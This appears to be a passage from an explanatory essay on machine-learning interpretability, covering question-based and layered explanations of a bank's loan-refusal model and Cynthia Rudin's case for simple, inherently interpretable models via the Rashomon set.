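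The main drawback is that somebody has to think of the right question. NLA explanations helped to reveal why an early Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian, but an auditor with an oracle could have learned this only by asking something relevant. Asking many questions also makes the explanation less compact, since ten unrelated yes/no answers can take ten bits. A short answer can still be false, so a narrower question makes an explanation easier to check but doesn't make it faithful.

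### Detail on request

A layered explanation starts with a summary and lets readers ask for more. Suppose the bank offers three layers, and most applicants stop after the first:

| Layer | Length | Applicants who read it | Average words read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main reason for the refusal | 20 words | 100% | 20 |
| Comparison with approved applicants | 100 words | 20% | 20 |
| Forty-line rule list | 400 words | 5% | 20 |

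Layering reduces the average amount people read, because few read the parts they don't need. The average applicant reads 60 of the full account's 520 words. One full account can also serve applicants, loan officers and engineers. But it is longer than the rule list alone, because layering adds the summary and comparison. The limits on short explanations still apply to each layer, so a first layer containing only the two-line rule would be as inaccurate as before.

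Juba and colleagues suggest a similar procedure for computers. The sender first tries a short message suited to a receiver with similar expectations, and sends a longer one if that fails. Braverman and Juba note that not knowing the receiver's expectations adds about 2 log₂ α bits to the message, but only roughly log₂ α or less if the receiver can say when to stop. When α is large, this cuts the extra length by about half or more.

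Readers have no equivalent of a checksum, the short number calculated from the correct text that lets a computer detect a failed message. Hase and Bansal's students gave fairly high ratings to explanations that barely helped them, so they might have stopped reading a layered explanation too early. A designer could ask readers to predict the model's decision in a new case and show the next layer if they get it wrong. This test would take some of the time that layering saves, but it would catch some readers who mistakenly think they have understood.

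### Choosing a simpler model

All these methods start from a complicated model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that the model often needn't be complicated. If the bank replaced its network with a short decision tree, the tree would be its own explanation, and the conflict between faithfulness and comprehensibility would disappear. The remaining question is how much accuracy the bank would lose.

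On a well-known set of credit data from the scoring company FICO, using a comprehensible model sacrifices almost no accuracy. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) presents a single small decision tree that predicts 72.3% of cases correctly, matching the complex models the researchers tested. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, reports a similar result from predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which bases its prediction on a weighted sum. Engineers could understand the simpler model, and their comments helped her team correct the data.

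Rudin explains such results with the Rashomon set, all the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. The name comes from the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for the existence of many different but equally good models. When outcomes are partly random, as loan repayments are, even the best model makes many mistakes, and the data can't clearly distinguish it from other good models. With 2,000 test cases, random variation makes an accuracy of 72% uncertain by about two percentage points either way, and many models fall within that range.

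A large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. Models can be thought of as points in a space, with similar models close together. If every complex model has a simple one within a certain distance, then a Rashomon set that contains a whole ball of that radius must also contain a simple model. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) develops this argument mathematically. The conclusion depends on simple models approximating complex ones well enough, which they can't do for some problems.

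The size of a Rashomon set is hard to measure directly, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a rule of thumb. If several very different kinds of model trained on the same data do about equally well, the set is probably large, and a simple model of similar accuracy may exist, though finding it can be difficult. Rudin says that Breiman saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy partly because the decision-tree program he used in the 1980s didn't search for the best tree overall. Modern programs can find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes, so at least some of the supposed trade-off came from the older search method.

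The argument is much weaker for images and language. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so there is little randomness to make good and mediocre models perform alike, and Rudin acknowledges that enormously complex networks dominate these fields. Nobody can replace a modern language model with a small decision tree. It may be possible to make a complex model somewhat easier to read, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* does, but most of its complexity remains.

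Even where a simple model is just as accurate, it can't explain decisions that another model has already made. Two models that each classify 72.3% of applicants correctly could disagree about as many as 55.4% of them, if they never made the same mistake. The bank can use the tree for future applicants, but a notice to someone the network refused still has to describe the network.
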